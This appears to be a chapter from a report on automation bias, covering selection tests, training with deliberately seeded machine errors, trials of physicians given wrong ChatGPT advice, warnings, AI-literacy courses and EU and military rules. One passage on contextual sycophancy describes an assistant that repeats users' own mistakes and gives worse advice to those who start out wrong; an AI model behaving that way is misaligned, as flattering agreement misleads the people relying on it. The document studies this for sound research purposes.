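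Defining good performance is the hardest part of designing a selection test for deference. The test has to score both failures that *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* separates, accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice, or it will favour people who reject all advice. Applicants would answer each case before seeing the system's advice, and some cases would have to include a problem that the system misses entirely.

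The test would also have to be long. Someone who accepts wrong advice 40% of the time could easily accept between two and eight of 12 wrong suggestions by chance, so a 12-item test would distinguish poorly between applicants. Kücking and colleagues used three wrong recommendations, which was enough to compare groups of nurses but not to judge an individual nurse.

The employer would then have to check whether the scores predict errors at work. The most informative way is to test applicants, hire some regardless of their scores, and see how they later respond to known errors inserted among their cases. Few employers hire enough people in one role to do this alone. The NTSB recommended that airlines pool anonymous data on which selection methods predict success, and hospitals could do the same.

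In Kücking and colleagues' study, women agreed with 34% of wrong recommendations and men with 44%, but individuals varied so much that a randomly chosen man would do better than a randomly chosen woman nearly 40% of the time. Preferring women would therefore be inaccurate as well as discriminatory. Even a test that ignores group membership could be unfair to people who are unfamiliar with the software or read its language slowly. The employer should check whether the same score predicts the same performance at work in each group, and whether the pass mark excludes capable people from one group more often than from another.

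Any pass mark will exclude some people who would have done well. Suppose test scores and the ability to catch a system's failures both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.42, as Singh and colleagues reported for their high scorers. If an employer accepts the top 50 of 100 applicants, about 32 of them will be better than average at catching failures, compared with 25 if it had chosen at random. But about 18 of the 50 it rejects would also have been better than average. Rejecting only the bottom ten would wrongly exclude about two such people, but only about 53% of those hired would be above average, compared with 50% under random selection. A hospital that is short of radiologists might do more harm than it prevents by accepting only the top half, and it could never detect the mistake from its own records, because the people it wrongly rejected would be working elsewhere.

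## Training with deliberate automation failures

An employer that cannot predict who will catch a machine's errors can still try to train the people it has. Ordinary practice with a decision aid may do little good, because a good aid rarely fails, and a trainee can finish the course without ever having seen it go wrong. Instructors can get round this by making the aid fail on purpose. A seeded error is a wrong recommendation that someone inserts to train or test the person who receives it. An instructor can also hold back an alarm that should have sounded. (The NTSB had a similar idea when it suggested that the flying pilot should sometimes make a deliberate error for a colleague to challenge.)

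Much of the evidence comes from psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology, who ran a series of experiments with a simulated spacecraft.

### The life-support simulation

The participants were engineering students who supervised the spacecraft's life-support system. The system kept cabin conditions within limits by itself until a fault occurred, such as a leaking valve or a sensor giving false readings. An alarm then came on, and a decision aid displayed a diagnosis and help with the repair. If the student ordered the wrong repair, the fault continued.

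Students could check the aid's diagnosis against the raw data, but they had to click on a tank, flow meter or graph to see each reading, which disappeared after ten seconds. They also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appeared at random, so checking competed with other work. They had spent about four hours learning to diagnose faults by hand, so they should have been able to recognise the aid's errors.

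Because every reading took a click, the researchers could log exactly what each student had looked at. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, turned this into a score:

verification score = relevant readings opened ÷ all readings relevant to checking that diagnosis

A student who opened three of the four relevant readings would score 0.75. A student who accepted a correct diagnosis without opening any would score zero, even though the repair worked. Most studies in earlier sections recorded only people's answers, which are a much weaker measure of how carefully they checked. To measure checking while the aid was silent, Bahner and colleagues counted how many readings students opened per minute in the two minutes before a fault.

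### False diagnoses and missed faults

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) let some trainees see an automated aid misdiagnose faults and only told others that it might fail. Those who had seen false diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly. But according to an exploratory analysis that Bahner and colleagues describe, these trainees didn't check the system any more often while the aid was silent.

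The experiment provides more evidence about checking than about errors. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, report that five of the 24 participants (21%) followed a false diagnosis in the test. If the groups were equal in size, the difference between them would have been statistically significant only if all five had been in the same group.

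Bahner and colleagues then tested the opposite failure with another 24 students, one of whom they later excluded. During training, half of the students used an aid that gave no alarm for two of the ten faults. The students wrote down every fault they noticed, and after each 20-minute unit the experimenter told them how well they had done, so they knew what the aid had missed. The other students trained with an aid that never failed. The experimenters warned both groups that the aid might fail and told them to cross-check it.

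In the test, which lasted 100 minutes, the aid missed the 10th and 13th faults and misdiagnosed the 14th.

| | Had met misses in training | Had only a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid was silent | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Omission errors at the first miss | 18.2% | 80% |
| Omission errors at the second miss | 18.2% | 22.2% |
| Relevant readings opened to check a diagnosis | About 60% | About 60% |
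| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

The difference at the first miss is striking, although the groups were small (the percentages imply two students out of 11 against eight out of ten). By the second miss the difference had almost disappeared, because the students who had only been warned had improved. Presumably they had learned from the first miss, which had driven the spacecraft's systems into an extremely critical state. So people can learn from real failures as well as seeded ones, but only after the damage has happened. Many professionals would not learn even then, because they seldom find out promptly what they and the machine both missed.

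Training with missed faults did nothing measurable for commission errors. Taken together, the two experiments suggest that people learn about the particular failure they have met:

| Failure in training | Checking while the aid is silent | Checking of its diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| False diagnoses | No clear change | More thorough |
| Missed faults | More frequent | No clear change |

This is a sensible way to learn, because a student whose aid had missed two faults out of ten but correctly diagnosed the other eight had good reason to watch the system more closely and no new reason to doubt a diagnosis. It is also an example of what Lee and See call specificity. But it means a course has to include every important kind of failure. A radiologist who has trained only on false marks may become good at dismissing marked blood vessels and still overlook a nodule that the software fails to mark.

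The "no clear change" entries are the weakest part of this evidence, since a real effect can easily go undetected in experiments with 24 people. The comparison of commission errors is also limited, because both groups had some experience of the aid failing. Even the students with only a warning had also experienced two misses by the time the wrong diagnosis appeared, at the 14th fault. About three-quarters of them still followed the wrong diagnosis.

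Another experiment, with 45 people and a similar simulation, supports the same conclusion. Some participants trained with an aid that missed faults, others with one that misdiagnosed them, and the rest with one that always worked. A week later, those whose aid had missed faults were very prone to accept a wrong diagnosis.

To cover every kind of failure, a course designer needs a list of them. In 2023, Skraaning and Jamieson proposed a classification that sorts automation errors by their visible symptoms, to help people design training scenarios. Mulder (2024) discusses it in *Framing Automation and Human Error* and proposes another to complement it. The list would have to be longer for a language model that advises doctors than for the spacecraft, because the model can fail in many more ways than staying silent or naming the wrong fault. For example, it might give the right diagnosis but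 the wrong dose.

### One wrong diagnosis at the start

In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) ran a larger experiment with 88 students. All of them had passed a test of diagnosing faults by hand and had been told to always cross-check the aid. For half of them, the aid got the first fault of the session wrong. It then diagnosed either five or 20 faults correctly before a final wrong diagnosis. The table shows how many students followed that final diagnosis.

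| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20.4%) |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

A single failure at the start was followed by a much lower rate of commission errors, which is the best result for seeded errors in the Berlin series. The result is fragile, because the difference would no longer have been statistically significant if one more student with an earlier failure had followed the final diagnosis. Almost all of the difference comes from the short sessions, and after 20 correct diagnoses the two groups differed by only one student.

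That could mean the protection wears off, or it could be chance. The checking data make chance the more likely explanation. In the long, two-hour sessions, students who had met an early failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% for the others, and the gap did not close as the session went on. The experiment found no sign that they took longer to decide.

Their trust in the aid fell sharply after the early failure and recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses, yet they went on checking just as much. An instructor who judged the training by asking people how much they trusted the aid would have wrongly concluded that the training's effect had worn off.

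### Looking without noticing

Eleven of the 88 students followed the final wrong diagnosis. Reichenbach and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as each student had decided, asked what they had looked at and what it had shown, and compared the answers with the log. They found three routes to a commission error:

- **Incomplete checking.** Six students had not opened all the readings they needed.
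- **Looking without noticing.** Four had opened everything but could not correctly report what they had seen.
- **Discounting the evidence.** One had opened everything, reported the contradiction correctly and followed the aid anyway. He could not give a clear reason.

Three of the four who looked without noticing said the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the aid's wrong diagnosis implied, when it had been much lower. They may have seen what they expected to see, or they may have seen the true figure and later filled in their memory from the diagnosis. Questions asked after the decision cannot distinguish between these explanations. Generally poor memory is less likely, because only four of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis had trouble recalling what they had checked.

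Manzey and colleagues, who describe the same 88 students in more detail, also report an experiment that measured attention without relying on memory. In it, 42 students had an aid and 14 had none. While the aid worked, it raised correct diagnoses to nearly 100%, compared with about 91% for students without it. When it gave its first wrong diagnosis, 18 of the 42 students followed it, although 13 of the 14 without an aid diagnosed the same fault correctly. Of those 18, 11 had opened all the information they needed to check the diagnosis.

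The log recorded how long students spent on each reading. Those who caught the error slowed down when the readings contradicted the aid. Those who missed it spent as long on each reading as they had when the aid was right. They still did the check they had learned, but apparently without thinking about the result.

The share of errors that involved a complete check was about 20% in the experiment with missed faults, 45% among the 88 students and 61% in the experiment with 42 aided students. Each share is based on only 11 to 18 people, so none is a reliable estimate for radiologists or pilots. They do show that a record of completed checks doesn't prove that anyone took in the evidence. A hospital that audited whether its radiologists opened the earlier X-ray would catch the first kind of error but miss the other two.

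People who follow a wrong recommendation for different reasons probably need different training. Those who skip checks may need to meet failures that a full check would have revealed. An instructor could ask those who look at the readings without noticing a contradiction to state each reading and what it implies before comparing it with the diagnosis. For example, a radiologist might have to write down the size of the spot on both X-rays. The Berlin experiments did not test this. Neither exercise would obviously help someone who sees the contradiction and still sides with the aid.

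### Can training prevent automation bias?

These results seem to conflict with *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which concluded that training cannot prevent automation bias. The conflict is probably smaller than it looks, because Manzey co-wrote that review in the same year as the experiment with 88 students.

The review is right if "prevent" means "eliminate". Two of the 44 students who had experienced an earlier failure still followed the final wrong diagnosis, and two of the 11 who had trained with missed faults still overlooked the first miss in the test. The Berlin experiments also support the review's claim about instructions. All the students had been told that the aid could fail and that they should check it, yet 80% of one group overlooked the first miss. However, students who had seen the aid fail did better than those who had only been told that it could.

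This complements Skitka's experiment, in which explaining automation errors reduced only commission errors. Seeded misses reduced omission errors in Berlin, at least the first time, possibly because students who have experienced a miss stop taking the absence of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong and go back to scanning the readings, which a lecture beforehand did not achieve. But the tasks and training differed too much to compare the two methods directly, and neither experiment tested professionals with years of experience using a reliable machine.

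### How many people a convincing trial needs

Most of these experiments were too small to measure the effect of training well. Each participant can be tested on an unexpected failure only once, because seeing the first wrong diagnosis is itself a form of training. Each person therefore contributes a single yes-or-no result, which is very little information.

Suppose that 20% of people follow a wrong diagnosis without the training and 5% do with it. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group is

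n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and m is their average. The 1.96 sets the conventional 5% limit on false positives, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size if it exists. With p₁ = 0.20, p₂ = 0.05 and m = 0.125, the result is

n = (0.917 + 0.383)² ÷ 0.0225 ≈ 75.1

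So the trial needs 76 people in each group, or 152 in all. With 44 in each group, as in the experiment with 88 students, the power is about 57%. With 12 in each group, it is below 20%, so the trial would usually fail to detect an effect even if the training prevented three-quarters of these errors. If the training only halved the error rate, from 20% to 10%, the trial would need 199 people in each group.

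Small trials also tend to exaggerate the effects they find. Nine of the 44 untrained students made the error, so the result could be significant only if two or fewer of the trained students did, a reduction of more than three-quarters. A smaller reduction, even a useful one, would not have been significant. One early failure therefore probably reduces errors by less than the observed fall from 20.4% to 4.5%.

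Few hospitals employ 152 radiologists, so a proper trial would need several hospitals. Testing each person on several kinds of failure would help a little, but the Berlin results show that experiencing a failure can change how people respond to the same failure later.

### Wrong advice from a chatbot

Students could check the Berlin aid's short diagnosis against the readings, but a current chatbot argues for its answer, and the user may have nothing to check it against. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) studied how people respond when such an assistant keeps giving bad advice. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of them with an advisor, usually a language model, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers.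 The researchers had the model argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never in the first four conversations, and used the fifth to see what participants had learned from this record.

The effect of an assistant's past accuracy on how often it persuaded people depended on whether they found out the correct answer after each conversation. When they did, an assistant that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people showed no sign of having learned to distrust an assistant that had given four wrong answers in a row.

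The difficulty of the questions partly explains this. When 90 other students answered them without help, they got only 47% right, slightly worse than guessing. Participants were not allowed to look anything up, so they had no way to recognise a wrong answer unless somebody revealed it. An instructor who slips wrong recommendations into a doctor's practice cases, but never reveals which ones they were, is testing the doctor rather than training them. The training in Berlin included feedback, either from the experimenter or from an alarm that stayed on after a wrong repair.

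But feedback doesn't always work. The health workers in Choudhury and colleagues' study got feedback after every case but didn't become noticeably more cautious. Their AI was wrong about half the time, so learning that one recommendation was wrong did little to help them judge the next. Many participants in Jones and colleagues' study had something easier to learn, that an assistant was always right or always wrong. Real decision aids are mostly right and occasionally wrong, so their users have the harder task of learning which cases to suspect.

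There is little sign that the participants learned this. In the final conversation, the assistant argued for the right answer with some people and the wrong answer with others. Jones and colleagues found only limited evidence that the assistant was more persuasive when it argued for the right answer, and only among people who were already very confident in their first answer. Feedback seems to have changed how much people relied on the advice more than it improved their choice of when to rely on it, a distinction that Guo and colleagues make.

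### Retention, transfer and too much distrust

There is little evidence on how long the effects last. In the main Berlin experiments, students took the test on the same day they encountered the failures. In the experiment with 45 people, the kind of failure used in training still had an effect a week later, but the differences in trust disappeared during the test. A week is also short compared with the months that hospital or airline staff may go between training and the next serious failure, during which they would see thousands of correct recommendations. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that a few hours in a laboratory can only imitate what develops at work over months and years.

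It is also uncertain whether the lesson transfers to busier conditions. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* describes an experiment in which people's only task was to classify vessels with an automated aid. The paper warns that people with several tasks may stop keeping track of how well an aid performs and fall back on their earlier opinion of it. This is a conjecture, but it is a good reason to include deliberate errors in realistic workloads as well as in quiet practice sessions.

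Tiredness may not make people more likely to follow wrong advice. In another Berlin experiment, seven of 16 students followed the aid's first wrong diagnosis during the day, but only one of 16 did so at night after more than 20 hours awake. The tired students checked more, perhaps because they knew they were likely to make mistakes. The extra checking slowed their responses in one of their other tasks, and people who are tired every week might not make the same effort.

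Seeded errors could also make people reject good advice. The main Berlin experiments measured whether students accepted wrong diagnoses, not whether they rejected correct ones. Excessive distrust was probably rare there because the readings gave trained students a clear answer, which X-rays often don't. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* lists confidence in one's ability to decide without advice among the reasons people avoid using AI, and a radiologist who has just caught a series of seeded errors may well become overconfident in that ability.

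Suppose software is right in 950 of 1,000 cases. Before training, radiologists follow 40% of its wrong advice and reject 2% of its right advice, which makes 20 + 19 = 39 errors. After training, they follow 10% of the wrong advice but reject 6% of the right advice, which makes 5 + 57 = 62 errors. The training prevents three-quarters of the commission errors but makes the radiologists less accurate overall. It would be worthwhile only if following wrong advice did more than about two and a half times as much harm as rejecting right advice.

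Trainees need to see enough seeded errors to learn from them, but if the software is wrong in a fifth of practice cases and only one in 50 real cases, they may learn to expect ten times too many errors. An instructor can reduce this risk by telling trainees that the practice cases contain extra errors, giving the real error rate where it is known, and including difficult cases in which the software is right and the trainee's first impression is likely to be wrong.

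## Courses and legal duties on AI literacy

Training with seeded errors takes a simulator, an instructor and hours of practice. Telling people how AI goes wrong, in a course or in a sentence on the screen, takes far fewer resources and is roughly what the European Union now requires of organisations under the name "AI literacy". The evidence that this information changes what people do is limited and mixed.

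### What a course teaches

Suppose a doctor asks a chatbot what might explain a patient's chest pain. A course on AI literacy would teach the doctor how such models err, for example by stating an invented fact as fluently as a true one. It would also teach the doctor how to question the model, perhaps by asking what counts against its first diagnosis. Finally, it would cover when to verify an answer, which is always worthwhile for a drug dose but usually not for the wording of a referral letter.

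*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) adds that many users don't realise a model's explanations can be inconsistent or misrepresent how it reached its answer. Accuracy figures, such as a score of 85% on MMLU (a standard exam for language models), also mean little to most people, so the paper suggests plain summaries of how a model is likely to behave.

A course can cover dozens of failures in an afternoon, including some the learner will never meet, whereas the Berlin students had to experience a missed fault before they watched for the next one. But people can know about a failure and still not catch it. The airline pilots who shut down a healthy engine could state the correct rule on a questionnaire afterwards.

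Doctors may also need the habit of guarding against automation bias more than they need the concept. *Artificial Intelligence-Related Risks in Interventional Pulmonology* cites a survey of lung specialists in which only 38% had heard of automation bias, but 81% recognised its relevance to their work once they read a definition. A five-minute lecture could explain the term, but it might not change how the specialists work.

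Some proposals combine instruction with practice. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (2026), a review of AI in the treatment of severe infections, recommends that clinicians learn to assess the patient before consulting the AI, check whether its advice contradicts the patient's condition, and pause if it does. It also recommends simulations in which the advice is deliberately wrong. These ideas are sensible, but the review does not report a trial of them all together.

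### Forty-four trained physicians

Qazi and colleagues tested whether doctors trained in AI literacy would still follow wrong AI advice. Their trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

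Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional sources. The recommendations were free of errors for half of the physicians, but for the other half the researchers had deliberately put errors into those for three of the six patients. Three doctors who did not know which group each physician was in scored the answers on the range of diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps.

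| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7) |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages include three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the loss on the other three was about 28 points in reasoning and 37 in the leading diagnosis. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably even larger.

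Even after 20 hours of training, these doctors were still swayed by wrong AI advice. But the trial could not show whether the training helped, because every doctor had taken it. Untrained doctors might have lost 30 points, or 14, or fewer. The course could even have increased reliance, since people who have learned to write good prompts may feel surer of the answers they get. To find out, researchers would have to assign some doctors to the course and others to a waiting list, then give both groups the same wrong advice.

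The trial also had no group that worked without ChatGPT, which makes it harder to judge how much harm the wrong advice did. Suppose doctors would score 70% on a case without advice, 90% with right advice and 60% with wrong advice. The trial would show a gap of 30 points, but 20 of those would come from right advice raising scores and only 10 from wrong advice lowering them.

A companion trial by the same team did include such a group. LUMS, the Pakistani university where Qazi teaches, reports that 58 physicians took part. Those with GPT-4o scored 71% on diagnostic reasoning, and those with conventional online resources scored 43%. The 43% is not comparable with the 73.3% above, because the two trials had different participants and may have differed in difficulty. The two figures therefore don't show that even flawed advice is better than none.

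LUMS concludes that training in how to evaluate AI output is essential. That may be true, but the companion trial cannot show it either, because all 58 physicians had received the training. The 28-point advantage is the effect of access to GPT-4o among trained doctors. The preprint, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, describes the effect of such training on diagnosis as unknown, and it was still unknown after the trial.

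In the companion trial, GPT-4o alone outscored the physicians who used it, but the physicians did better in 31% of cases. Qazi said these cases involved red flags and contextual factors that the AI seemed to have missed. A course that taught this finding would give doctors a better idea of where to look for errors than one that taught only that AI makes mistakes.

### Does it matter that the bad advice came from an AI?

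Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied to the trial that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. A confident but mistaken letter from a consultant, or a mislabelled blood sample, might have misled the same physicians as badly. The trial compared right advice with wrong advice, both from ChatGPT. To show that errors mislead physicians more when they come from an AI, it would have needed a third group that received the same errors under a colleague's name.

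This is a good objection to the label "automation bias", but it doesn't change the danger to patients. The objection matters more for the choice of training. If any fluent and plausible error has this effect, a lesson on how language models work addresses the wrong problem, and doctors would gain more from practice in checking any claim against the patient's findings. The source may still matter, as it did in the photograph experiment by Logg and colleagues, although guessing a stranger's weight is very different from making a diagnosis.

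Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu also argue against teaching the same scepticism everywhere. They propose four zones for matching the workflow to two things, how accurate the AI is compared with the clinician and how far their errors overlap. The arithmetic of overriding suggests a different division of labour for each combination:

| | Errors overlap little | Errors overlap heavily |
|---|---|---|
| **AI more accurate** | Follow the AI by default, and check for the errors it is known to make | Follow the AI, and look for new evidence, such as another test, instead of rereading the same data |
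| **Clinician more accurate** | The clinician decides, and the AI's disagreement prompts a second look | The AI adds little accuracy, so use it only if it saves time |

The Danish dispatchers and their cardiac-arrest model were in the top right cell, so a course that taught the dispatchers to doubt the model would have made matters worse. The physicians in the companion trial seem closer to the top left, since GPT-4o was better on average but the physicians caught things it missed.

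It is hard to know which cell applies. The chest X-ray figures from the NHS suggest that the same software can be in one cell for nodules and another for cavities. A new version can also change which cell the software is in. Qazi's team were using ChatGPT-5.1 by their next trial, and a doctor who learned in 2025 which mistakes GPT-4o makes would need to learn which ones the newer model makes.

*Human-AI dyads need new evaluation models* summarises a separate article in which Rodman and Zwaan say that the useful test is whether a clinician with AI reasons better than a clinician alone. Vaccaro and colleagues set a higher bar by comparing the human-AI pair with whichever of the two did better alone. The trial with 44 physicians did not make the comparison that Rodman and Zwaan recommend.

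### Warnings compared with no warning

Researchers can test a warning more easily than a course because they can give it to one group and withhold it from another in a single afternoon. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) ran three such tests using an invented disease.

Participants looked at pictures of tissue and decided whether dark or light cells were in the majority, which told them whether the patient was ill. After practising until they could do this, they classified 60 samples with labels from a simulated AI, which mislabelled ten. The errors were systematic. In the first experiment, for example, the AI mislabelled every sample with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. Participants then classified 25 more after hearing that the AI had been switched off.

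In the first experiment, some of the 175 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and the rest read neither statement. In the second, 198 people recruited online read that AI can reduce human error, and half also read that it is "not infallible" and can be biased. The third repeated the second with 243 people and added a group that read the warning but never had the AI's help. The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of sample that the AI always got wrong.

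| Experiment | Information | Errors with the AI | Errors afterwards, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | Neither | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

The general warning, worded the same way in both experiments, nearly halved these errors in the second but barely reduced them in the third. Pooling the two gives an error rate of about 24% with the warning and 32% without it, so a reduction of around a quarter is a reasonable guess. People who never had the AI hardly ever made these mistakes, as the last row shows. In the third experiment, the AI's wrong labels raised the error rate by about 31 percentage points, and the warning lowered it by three.

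Vicente and Matute conclude that it is better to emphasise an AI's error rate than its accuracy. Students who read that the AI was "20% wrong" did better than those who read that it was "80% correct", but the difference was not statistically significant. The "20% wrong" group did significantly better only than students who had read neither figure, and only in the second half of the assisted samples. Vicente and Matute also cite experiments by Kim and Song, in which people accepted less advice after reading either figure and the wording made no difference.

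They also report that the warning made people less likely to keep making the AI's mistakes after the AI was removed. The second experiment supports this. In the third, the unwarned group differed significantly from people who had never had the AI, while the warned group did not. But testing the warning's effect requires comparing the warned and unwarned groups directly, and they did not differ significantly from each other.

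Students in the first experiment who had read nothing about the AI's accuracy followed it more than the other students did. Yet they estimated afterwards that it had been wrong 22% of the time, close to the true figure of 17%, so ignorance of its fallibility was not the main problem. People who know only the average error rate can't tell which recommendation to doubt. None of the warnings mentioned that the AI failed on one recognisable kind of sample. A warning that did might have worked much better, but Vicente and Matute did not test one.

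The warnings did no visible harm in the first experiment, as all three groups did about equally well on samples the AI got right. That is reassuring only for easy tasks, where people can see the right answer themselves. With an ambiguous X-ray, a warned reader may well start to reject good advice.

Other warnings have failed completely. Vicente and Matute describe a 2023 study in which Vered and colleagues told participants about the AI's limitations and possible sources of error, and that they could contradict it. The participants followed its wrong recommendations anyway. The experiments differ in too many ways to show why some warnings work and others don't.

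### A lesson, a chatbot and the user's own mistakes

*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) tested an AI-literacy lesson with people who used an AI assistant to produce rankings for a survival scenario. The lesson did not significantly affect the accuracy of their final rankings. The only significant predictor of that accuracy was the quality of each person's first ranking.

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, may help to explain this. People with worse first rankings also received worse advice, and the advice was poorer when the assistant repeated more of the user's mistakes. Software that marks X-rays isn't given the radiologist's opinion, but users often tell a chatbot what they think before it answers. Its agreement is then weak evidence that they are right. A course could teach people to ask the question before revealing their own answer, which is more specific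 than teaching general caution.

*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot that combined a lecture on the capabilities and limits of AI with a practice case. The 185 second-year medical students ranked possible diagnoses, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy rose for 65 students, fell for 26 and stayed the same for 94. Students with the weakest initial answers gained most, no doubt partly because they had the most room to improve.

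All the students heard the lecture, so the pilot, like the trials in Pakistan, cannot show what difference the teaching made. Without the lecture, the number who got worse might have been 50, or still 26. Hayden and colleagues infer that students could not reliably tell helpful influence from harmful influence, because those who improved and those who got worse both rated the AI as more influential than the rest did. But the students rated how much the AI had affected them, not whether it had helped, and a student whom the chatbot had talked out of a right answer would be correct to call it influential.

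The better-controlled studies therefore tested short messages, and longer courses have hardly been tested. Skitka's experiment with explanations of automation errors is still one of the few to compare more instruction with less, and the West Point study could not separate the effects of training from those of selection. The next section discusses a later trial by Qazi's team, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, which gave trained physicians cues about the accuracy of each recommendation.

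### What European law requires

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025 to providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which use them at work. Its original wording, which DATUREX reproduces, required both to take measures to ensure "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff.

That wording lasted about a year and a half. An amendment proposed in November 2025 would have replaced the duty with encouragement, according to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*. The European Parliament voted to keep an obligation, which led to a compromise in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) confirms.

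The new Article 4 requires providers and deployers to take measures to "support the development of AI literacy", but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The stated reason is that a stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular. The European Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply.

The old version of the duty named a result, though a vague one, while the new version requires only effort. A hospital still has to consider what its staff already know, the setting in which they use the AI and the patients affected, so a generic video about chatbots might not be enough for radiologists. But a hospital that offers them a suitable course has probably complied even if they learn nothing.

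Article 14 relates more directly to deference. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, disregard or override their output, and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The Omnibus left the wording of both articles alone but postponed them, so neither is yet binding:

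- **2 December 2027** is the new date for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring.
- **2 August 2028** is the new date for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

The original dates were in August 2026 and August 2027. After the new dates, a high-risk system already on the market will generally be covered only if its design changes significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Commission can limit how Article 14 applies to some products where other EU law protects people equally well.

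Awareness is a modest goal, since even the unwarned students in Vicente and Matute's first experiment were well aware that the AI made mistakes. Vicente and Matute also point out that the legislation doesn't define adequate supervision or specify which competencies a supervisor needs.

A study of nurses at one Romanian hospital shows how hard it would be to check such rules with a survey. According to *Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use of an AI-Enabled Early-Warning System*, nurses who knew more about the law on AI were more likely to use a warning system as the hospital's procedures required. Nurses who had attended training also followed the procedures more often, but this link weakened once the analysis accounted for their legal knowledge. The study measured everything at one time, so it cannot show whether the training had any effect. Conscientious nurses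 may both attend more courses and follow more procedures. A nurse can also follow the procedure correctly without noticing that the system is wrong.

### The declaration on military AI

The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes. The nearest equivalent for armed forces is a political declaration that the United States developed and presented in The Hague in February 2023. Thirty-two states had endorsed it by 1 November 2023, and the US Air Force's 315th Airlift Wing later reported 47 endorsing states.

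*The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) reproduces the declaration's text with a commentary. Steene, a Pentagon adviser, helped develop the declaration. Under paragraph G, states should train people who use military AI, and those who approve its use, to understand its capabilities and limitations well enough to make judgments in context and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". Training those who approve its use is important because a commander may defer to a targeting system without operating it.

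This clause describes the right lesson for the reviewers in the Minab case who reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, but the Declaration is not legally binding.

Steene and Jenks write that understanding a system's capabilities and limitations will reduce the risk of automation bias. Most AI-literacy courses assume this, but the experiments support it only weakly.

None of these texts requires proof that training changes behaviour. An employer could comply with Article 4 by giving staff a well-chosen course, without testing how they respond to wrong advice. Articles 14 and 26 will require suitable design and competent people, but they set no maximum rate at which those people may accept the system's errors. States that endorsed the Declaration promised to release "appropriate information" about how they carry it out, which could be only a description of the training syllabus.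 Paragraph I calls for rigorous testing of military AI throughout its working life, but no paragraph provides for similar testing of the people who decide whether to follow it.

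## Judging the case before seeing the advice, and keeping the skill to do so

An employer can also change the order in which people work. The X-ray software in the earlier examples marks an image before the radiologist has looked at it. A different routine has three steps:

1. The person examines the case and records a judgment, with the main reasons for it.
2. The person looks at the advice.
3. The person gives a final answer and, if it differs from the first, writes down what changed it.

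The recorded judgment gives the person something to compare the advice with. It also lets the employer tell agreement from deference.

### A patient with chest pain

Suppose a man comes to an emergency department with sudden, severe chest pain that spreads to his back. His blood pressure is much lower in the left arm than in the right, and his ECG suggests a heart attack. Before opening the AI's assessment, the doctor writes that the patient probably has a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery, because of the sudden onset, the back pain and the unequal pressures. The doctor plans to scan the aorta before giving any blood thinners, which are standard treatment for a heart attack but can kill a patient with a torn aorta.

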